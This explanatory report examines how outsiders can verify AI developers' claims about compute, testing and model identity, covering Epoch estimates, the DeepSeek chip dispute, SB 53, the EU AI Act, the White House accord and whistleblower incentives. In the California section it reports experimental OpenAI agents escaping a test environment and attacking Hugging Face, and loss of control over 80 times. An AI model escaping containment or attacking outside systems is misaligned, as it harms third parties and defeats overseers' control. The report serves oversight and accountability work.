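Even people who keep honest records can disagree about whose compute is whose. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models from its own servers, and Epoch AI estimates that this might add as much as a quarter to the capacity OpenAI uses. Epoch leaves this capacity out of OpenAI's total but includes the equivalent for Anthropic, because Anthropic pays for it. A developer that claims to have declared "all our compute" needs to say how it counts capacity that cloud companies use to serve its models.

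### What outsiders can learn from accounts

Epoch AI made two estimates of OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025. The first was 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million, based on the 1.9 gigawatts of power that OpenAI disclosed and the mix of chips Nvidia was selling. The second was 1.64 million, based on $16.3 billion of reported cloud spending and typical rental prices. The agreement between them suggests that neither the power figure nor the spending figure is badly wrong.

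Anthropic's figures are less consistent. An OpenAI memo to investors put Anthropic's data-centre capacity at about three-quarters of OpenAI's, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. Epoch suggests several innocent explanations, including cheaper chips and growth late in the year. The capacity figure also came from a competitor.

Estimates like these can test a claim about a company's total capacity, but they are much too coarse to expose one hidden run. The interval for OpenAI is 940,000 H100-equivalents wide, enough for 94 clusters like the one in the example. A hidden run would be just as hard to detect from spending figures. At 40 percent utilisation, a run the size of GPT-4's takes about 7 million H100-hours, which at $2 an hour comes to $14 million, less than a thousandth of OpenAI's cloud spending in 2025. Baker and colleagues list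 financial audits only as a supplement to their main layers.

Securities filings are better evidence than press statements because a false filing can bring legal penalties. A company that files an S-1, the US registration document for selling shares to the public, must describe its material commitments, including large computing contracts. Anthropic filed an S-1 in 2026. These commitments are sums of money spread over several years, so they indicate roughly how much compute a company expects to have, but not when the chips will arrive or what they will run.

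Suppliers' financial filings give auditors an independent check on a developer's declaration. The cloud company CoreWeave disclosed in its 2025 prospectus that Microsoft provided 62 percent of its 2024 revenue. Nvidia wrote in an annual report that "one AI research and deployment company" had contributed a meaningful amount of its revenue by renting computing power from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI thinks this is very likely OpenAI, which describes itself in those words. An auditor who found a large contract in a supplier's filing but nothing matching it in the developer's declaration would have good reason to ask the developer about it.

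### The dispute over DeepSeek

DeepSeek's V3 shows how a true figure for one training run can leave a company's total compute unknown. In its December 2024 technical report, DeepSeek wrote that training the model took 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower chip-to-chip connections, built to comply with US export rules. It put the cost at $5.576 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. DeepSeek said this excluded earlier research and experiments, but many commentators still treated it as the full cost of developing the model.

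Outsiders could check whether the figure was plausible. DeepSeek had published V3's weights, so anyone could confirm the model's size. That size and the 14.8 trillion training tokens DeepSeek reported give the estimate of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. H800s running at their top 16-bit speed could do about 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2.788 million GPU hours, so the chips would have needed a utilisation of about 33 percent, which is ordinary. Training V3 as DeepSeek described therefore didn't require implausible efficiency, though DeepSeek could still have misstated the number of tokens or hours.

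The argument then moved to how many chips DeepSeek had. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, said DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s. The research firm SemiAnalysis also estimated about 50,000 chips, but across Nvidia's whole Hopper generation, with about 10,000 H100s, about 10,000 H800s and the rest H20s. An H20 has only about 15 percent of an H100's 8-bit speed, so the SemiAnalysis estimate is equivalent to roughly 24,500 H100s, about half of Wang's figure.

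Neither estimate contradicted DeepSeek's report. DeepSeek said it had trained V3 on 2,048 chips, which would have taken about 57 days. If it had 50,000 chips, the run used about 4 percent of them, and the report did not cover how the rest were used.

In June 2025, a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had obtained large volumes of H100s despite the export rules. Nvidia replied that its own review found DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. In September, DeepSeek published a paper in *Nature* about R1, the reasoning model it had built on V3. DeepSeek put the cost of the additional training at $294,000, using 512 H800s, and acknowledged that it had also used older A100s for preparatory experiments. That supports the view that the published costs covered only part of DeepSeek's work, but the paper didn't give the company's total number of chips. To settle the question, outsiders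 would need purchase and rental records for the whole fleet and an account of what each cluster did.

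## What does a false claim cost, and who would expose it?

The purchase and rental records that would settle the argument about DeepSeek's chips presumably exist, and some of its employees and suppliers must have seen them. Outsiders without such records may still have reason to believe a developer if it would lose a lot by lying and somebody who knew the truth would probably reveal it.

Suppose a company would gain $50 million by releasing a model a month early, but would have to claim falsely that it had finished its tests. If the lie has a 10 percent chance of being discovered, a $1 million fine costs the company $100,000 on average. Leaving aside lost customers, the company gains by lying. At those odds, only a fine above $500 million would deter it.

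Deterrence also makes the statement better evidence. If every company that finished its tests says it did, and nine in ten of those that didn't finish say the same, the statement has a likelihood ratio of only 1.1 (1/0.9). If the threat of punishment cuts nine in ten to two in ten, the ratio rises to 5 (1/0.2).

The risk of exposure deters false claims only when they are specific enough to be proved false. A dishonest company can write "we tested the model thoroughly" with little risk. It takes a bigger risk if it writes that two outside firms each spent 200 hours attacking the final version with its filters turned off, because either firm could contradict it.

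Punishing false statements may also encourage silence. A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objects that the law's ban on misleading statements gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. Lawmakers can counter this by requiring some disclosures, but companies then have a reason to keep them vague.

### Which laws punish a false claim?

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Whom it binds | Claims it can reach | Maximum penalty |
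|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ FLOP, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Red-teaming for catastrophic risks; the other two only where they bear on those risks | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Developers above the same thresholds | Much the same | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
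| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Companies offering general-purpose models in the EU | Red-teaming and training compute; identity in part | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| US consumer-protection law | In force | Almost any business | Any claim that matters to customers, especially model identity | Varies; $2,500 per violation under California's unfair-competition law |
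| US securities law | In force | Companies that sell shares, including private ones | Any claim that matters to investors | Damages, fines, and prison for wilful fraud |

#### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) forbids developers to make "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their most powerful models. Large developers must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and not misstate how well they follow it. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A false claim that a model responds well to people in distress would normally fall outside the ban.

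The law exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. A careless company could therefore be liable even if it believed what it published. A company that reported only its flattering results could also be liable, since a true statement can mislead.

SB 53 does less about the other two claims. A developer must publish a new report when it deploys a substantially modified model, but its own framework determines what counts as substantial. It doesn't have to list its data centres, but it must regularly send the state summaries, which the public can't see, of its assessments of catastrophic risks from models it uses internally. Leaving out a dangerous secret model could make a summary misleading.

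Late amendments cut the maximum penalty under California's AI safety law from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged at least three violations by OpenAI. OpenAI had promised in its framework to give each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control, but the system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra gave none. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied and that its older safety framework remained the foundation of its approach. Three maximum fines would total $3 million, less than OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud services every two hours in 2025.

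Anyone could check the accusation because OpenAI had made a precise promise. A company that promised only to "assess risks appropriately" would have been much harder to accuse. This gives developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague, since they write the frameworks themselves.

California has since sued OpenAI, as Barmann reported in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (2026). The case concerns a July 2026 incident in which experimental OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. According to the complaint, OpenAI learned of the two-and-a-half-day attack only days later,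 when Hugging Face told it.

That allegation concerns the tests' security, not their thoroughness, but it involves a specific assurance that events could contradict. The complaint's title page cites unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, not SB 53. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the incident fell outside SB 53's disclosure rules. OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily and later asked the state to extend the law to models still in training.

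The attorney general's office can also demand documents, which most outsiders can't. It subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, according to its press release *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In its complaint, the state says OpenAI has admitted to the office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But the state also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026). If that is true, even a state with subpoena power can struggle to get the full record.

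#### New York

New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours, not 15 days, to report most critical safety incidents. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said the state could sue developers for making false statements as well as for failing to file reports. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) lists fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations.

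New York has prepared to enforce the RAISE Act before it takes effect. The state opened a registration site on 10 November, and its attorney general announced a dedicated AI unit a week later, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The public may learn little from the incident reports because the law exempts them from public-records requests, as Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) points out.

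#### The European Union

The EU AI Act's fines are large enough to change the earlier calculation. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, a fine of 3 percent is $600 million. A 10 percent chance of paying it costs $60 million on average, more than the $50 million gain from lying.

The EU AI Act requires the developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing. It presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer must notify the European Commission when a model reaches that level. Developers must also record how much compute they used in training. These duties apply to models offered in the EU, so they don't produce a complete list of a company's data centres or of the models it trains.

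The Commission can ask a developer for information and test a model, either itself or through independent experts it appoints. It can fine a company for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. A regulator can therefore make a vague claim precise by asking which snapshot the company tested, when, and whether customers now use the same one.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their most powerful models, with adequate access, time and resources. They may skip this if a model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they looked early for qualified evaluators and couldn't appoint any. Companies initially decide for themselves whether an exception applies, but they must justify the decision to the Commission's AI Office. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google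 signed the Code in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Companies that haven't signed must still comply with the Act.

#### Customers and investors

Consumer-protection law applies most readily to claims about model identity, because a customer who pays for one model and gets another has a familiar kind of complaint. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a claim that is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. In 2025 it accused Workado of advertising an AI-text detector as 98 percent accurate when a test on general text had found it 53 percent accurate. If Workado had instead called the detector "industry-leading," nobody could have tested the claim in the same way, and courts often dismiss such claims as puffery.

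The FTC usually can't fine a developer for a first deceptive statement, though it can for breaking a later order. The federal government may also be reluctant to bring such cases. Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump left the FTC off his list of agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

Securities law punishes lies to investors much more severely. In 2025 US prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with falsely telling investors that AI completed over 90 percent of purchases. They alleged that the true rate was effectively zero and that workers abroad completed the purchases. The alleged deception resembles secretly replacing one AI model with another, except that people replaced the AI.

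The rules for share offerings cover even some statements of opinion. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that an opinion in a registration document can mislead investors if it leaves out important facts about how the company formed it. A company that wrote "we believe our red-teaming was thorough" in such a document without having checked could therefore be liable. Saying nothing is less risky, because the court held in *Macquarie* (2024) that investors can't sue under the main anti-fraud rule over a pure omission, only over one that makes a statement misleading.

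Investors also need to show that a false statement was important to them. A small undeclared cluster might not be.

### The White House accord

Federal policy for the leading developers relies mainly on promises. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that on 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with four voluntary steps. The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, set up internal oversight teams, bring in outside assessors and have an independent board committee review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball found no announced way to enforce it.

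The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed on a timetable with the administration. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists the deadlines:

- **31 December 2026:** form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan for technical controls.
- **31 January 2027:** have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

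The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that one purpose of the controls is to keep models from accessing systems "in unexpected ways". None of the dated commitments requires a developer to declare its compute or show that customers use the model it tested.

The accord also leaves the auditor's job almost entirely undefined. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Stan adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The timetable doesn't set a minimum level of access either. A company could apparently comply by hiring a firm for the lowest of the four AI Assurance Levels or by giving auditors access like METR's at Anthropic, and either way the public would hear that the company had hired an auditor.

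Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI audits. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, which also sells audits, makes a similar argument in *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a Federal News Network commentary. Both firms could profit from rules that shut out cheaper competitors, and the commentary's summary mentions protecting careful auditors from being undercut. Still, the gap they describe is real. In Desai's example, a firm helps design a developer's controls and then audits them, and nothing in the accord rules this out.

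Some states are writing the missing rules. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that California passed two laws in September on who may verify AI systems and how independent auditors must be, and that Illinois adopted a law in July requiring major developers to have an independent audit every year. The Illinois law doesn't take effect until 2027, according to Chip Dispatch, and California's registry of auditors isn't due until January 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). In New York, a proposed second RAISE Act would require audits by state-licensed firms and might limit companies' computing resources (StateScoop, *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight*, 2026).

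Even when a promise is voluntary, a company that falsely claims to have kept it can face legal consequences. For example, it could face a consumer-protection case for a specific false statement such as "We have hired an external auditor."

### Who inside would know?

Penalties deter a developer from lying only if someone is likely to find out, and for many false claims, only an insider could.

| False claim | Who would know | Why they might not expose it |
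|---|---|---|
| The company red-teamed the model thoroughly | Testers, their managers, outside contractors | Each sees only part of the work, and people disagree about what is thorough |
| Customers use the tested model | Engineers who deploy models and route requests | A few people can make the change |
| The company has no secret data centre | Executives, finance staff, builders, technicians, suppliers | Those who know the site may not know that the company hasn't declared it |

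Weak red-teaming probably has the most witnesses but leaves the least conclusive proof. A tester can say that a week wasn't enough time to test the model, and the company can reply that it was, whereas an engineer who knows of a swapped model might have a configuration log that proves the swap.

People who never meet may each know only part of the truth about a secret data centre. An electrician knows that a building is full of servers and a lawyer knows which sites the company has declared, but neither can expose the lie without the other's information. If the company rents the chips, the only people who know what they are for may be a few of its staff and a few at the cloud company.

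### Two hundred people who could talk

Suppose 200 people know of a lie, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of disclosing it in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − 0.01)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

If the company is lying, there is about an 87 percent chance that the lie would come out within a year. A year without a disclosure would therefore multiply the odds that the company is honest by about 7.5 (1/0.13), assuming no false accusations.

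The chance of exposure depends heavily on how many people know the claim is false. It falls to 18 percent with 20 people and to 5 percent with five. A company can keep the group small by telling each team only what it needs to know.

It also depends on the 1 percent rate, which nobody has measured for AI companies. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) estimated a rate of about 4 in a million per person per year from three real secrets that came out, including the US National Security Agency's surveillance programme. At that rate, 200 people would have less than a 0.1 percent chance of exposing a lie within a year. Grimes deliberately chose assumptions that favoured the conspirators, and counted about 30,000 people for the surveillance programme, many of whom may have known nothing about it, so the rate among people who do know is probably higher. Even so, 1 percent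 could be far too high.

The assumption of independence is just as doubtful. Colleagues share managers, contracts and beliefs about the company's mission, and many own its shares, so what keeps one of them quiet is likely to keep the others quiet too. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the employees are so loyal that none would ever talk, and that otherwise each has a 2 percent chance of talking in a given year. The average chance per person is still 1 percent a year, but the chance of exposure within a year falls from 87 to 49 percent. Waiting longer hardly helps, because the chance of exposure can never exceed 50 percent. Even many years without a disclosure can at most double the odds that the company is honest.

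Dependence can also have the opposite effect after someone has spoken. One disclosure may persuade others that they can safely confirm it, which makes a true accusation easier to tell from a false one.

### Protection and rewards

SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees who report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That should include many red-teamers, but probably not an accountant who notices payments for an undeclared site. The law also requires large developers to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports.

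Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection. One amendment removed contractors, according to the California Legislature's analysis. This is a serious gap because outside testers are among the people best placed to notice when a system card misdescribes their work.

Other employees have some protection under an older California law, which covers reports to public bodies about suspected violations of any law. Reporting a false statement that breaks SB 53 should qualify, but reporting a misleading claim that breaks no law would not. SB 53's own protections cover reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. They don't cover leaks to journalists, and the law exempts employees' reports from public-records requests, so the public might never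 learn of a report that follows the rules.

The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and it protects contractors as well as employees. In the US, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the Senate in May 2025, would extend federal protection to people, including contractors, who report AI security weaknesses or violations.

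Protection from dismissal may not be enough to persuade an employee to report a false claim if their shares would lose value when the company got into trouble. A bounty could offset that loss. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) already pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects when penalties exceed $1 million, and its program could cover lies to a developer's investors. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which two senators proposed in 2025, would offer similar rewards for reporting illegal exports of AI chips.

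Rewards tied to fines work only if the fines are large. A reward of 30 percent of SB 53's maximum fine would be $300,000, which wouldn't compensate a senior researcher for losing a career and millions of dollars in shares. SB 53 offers no such reward, though an employee who successfully sues over retaliation can recover legal fees.

### What insiders have revealed so far

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had threatened departing employees with the loss of their vested shares if they didn't sign agreements never to criticise the company. OpenAI apologised and released former staff from those terms. That July, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that the company's agreements had also discouraged staff from going to regulators. While such terms were in force, silence from former employees was very weak evidence that nothing was wrong.

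The same month, The Washington Post reported employees' accounts that OpenAI had squeezed safety testing of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI replied that it hadn't cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. Both sides agreed that the tests took place but disagreed about how much testing was enough. According to Duball, The New York Times reported in September 2026, based on internal emails, that OpenAI had sped up testing without adequate security checks, despite staff warnings months before the Hugging Face attack.

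In 2024, a former OpenAI employee told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India before the two companies' joint safety board had approved it. Microsoft first denied this and then confirmed it. The test took place in late 2022, so the public learned of it about a year and a half later, long after GPT-4 had gone on sale.

None of these disclosures involved a secret data centre. That is some evidence that no large one exists, since many people would have to build and run it, but very little evidence against a small cluster that only a dozen people know about.
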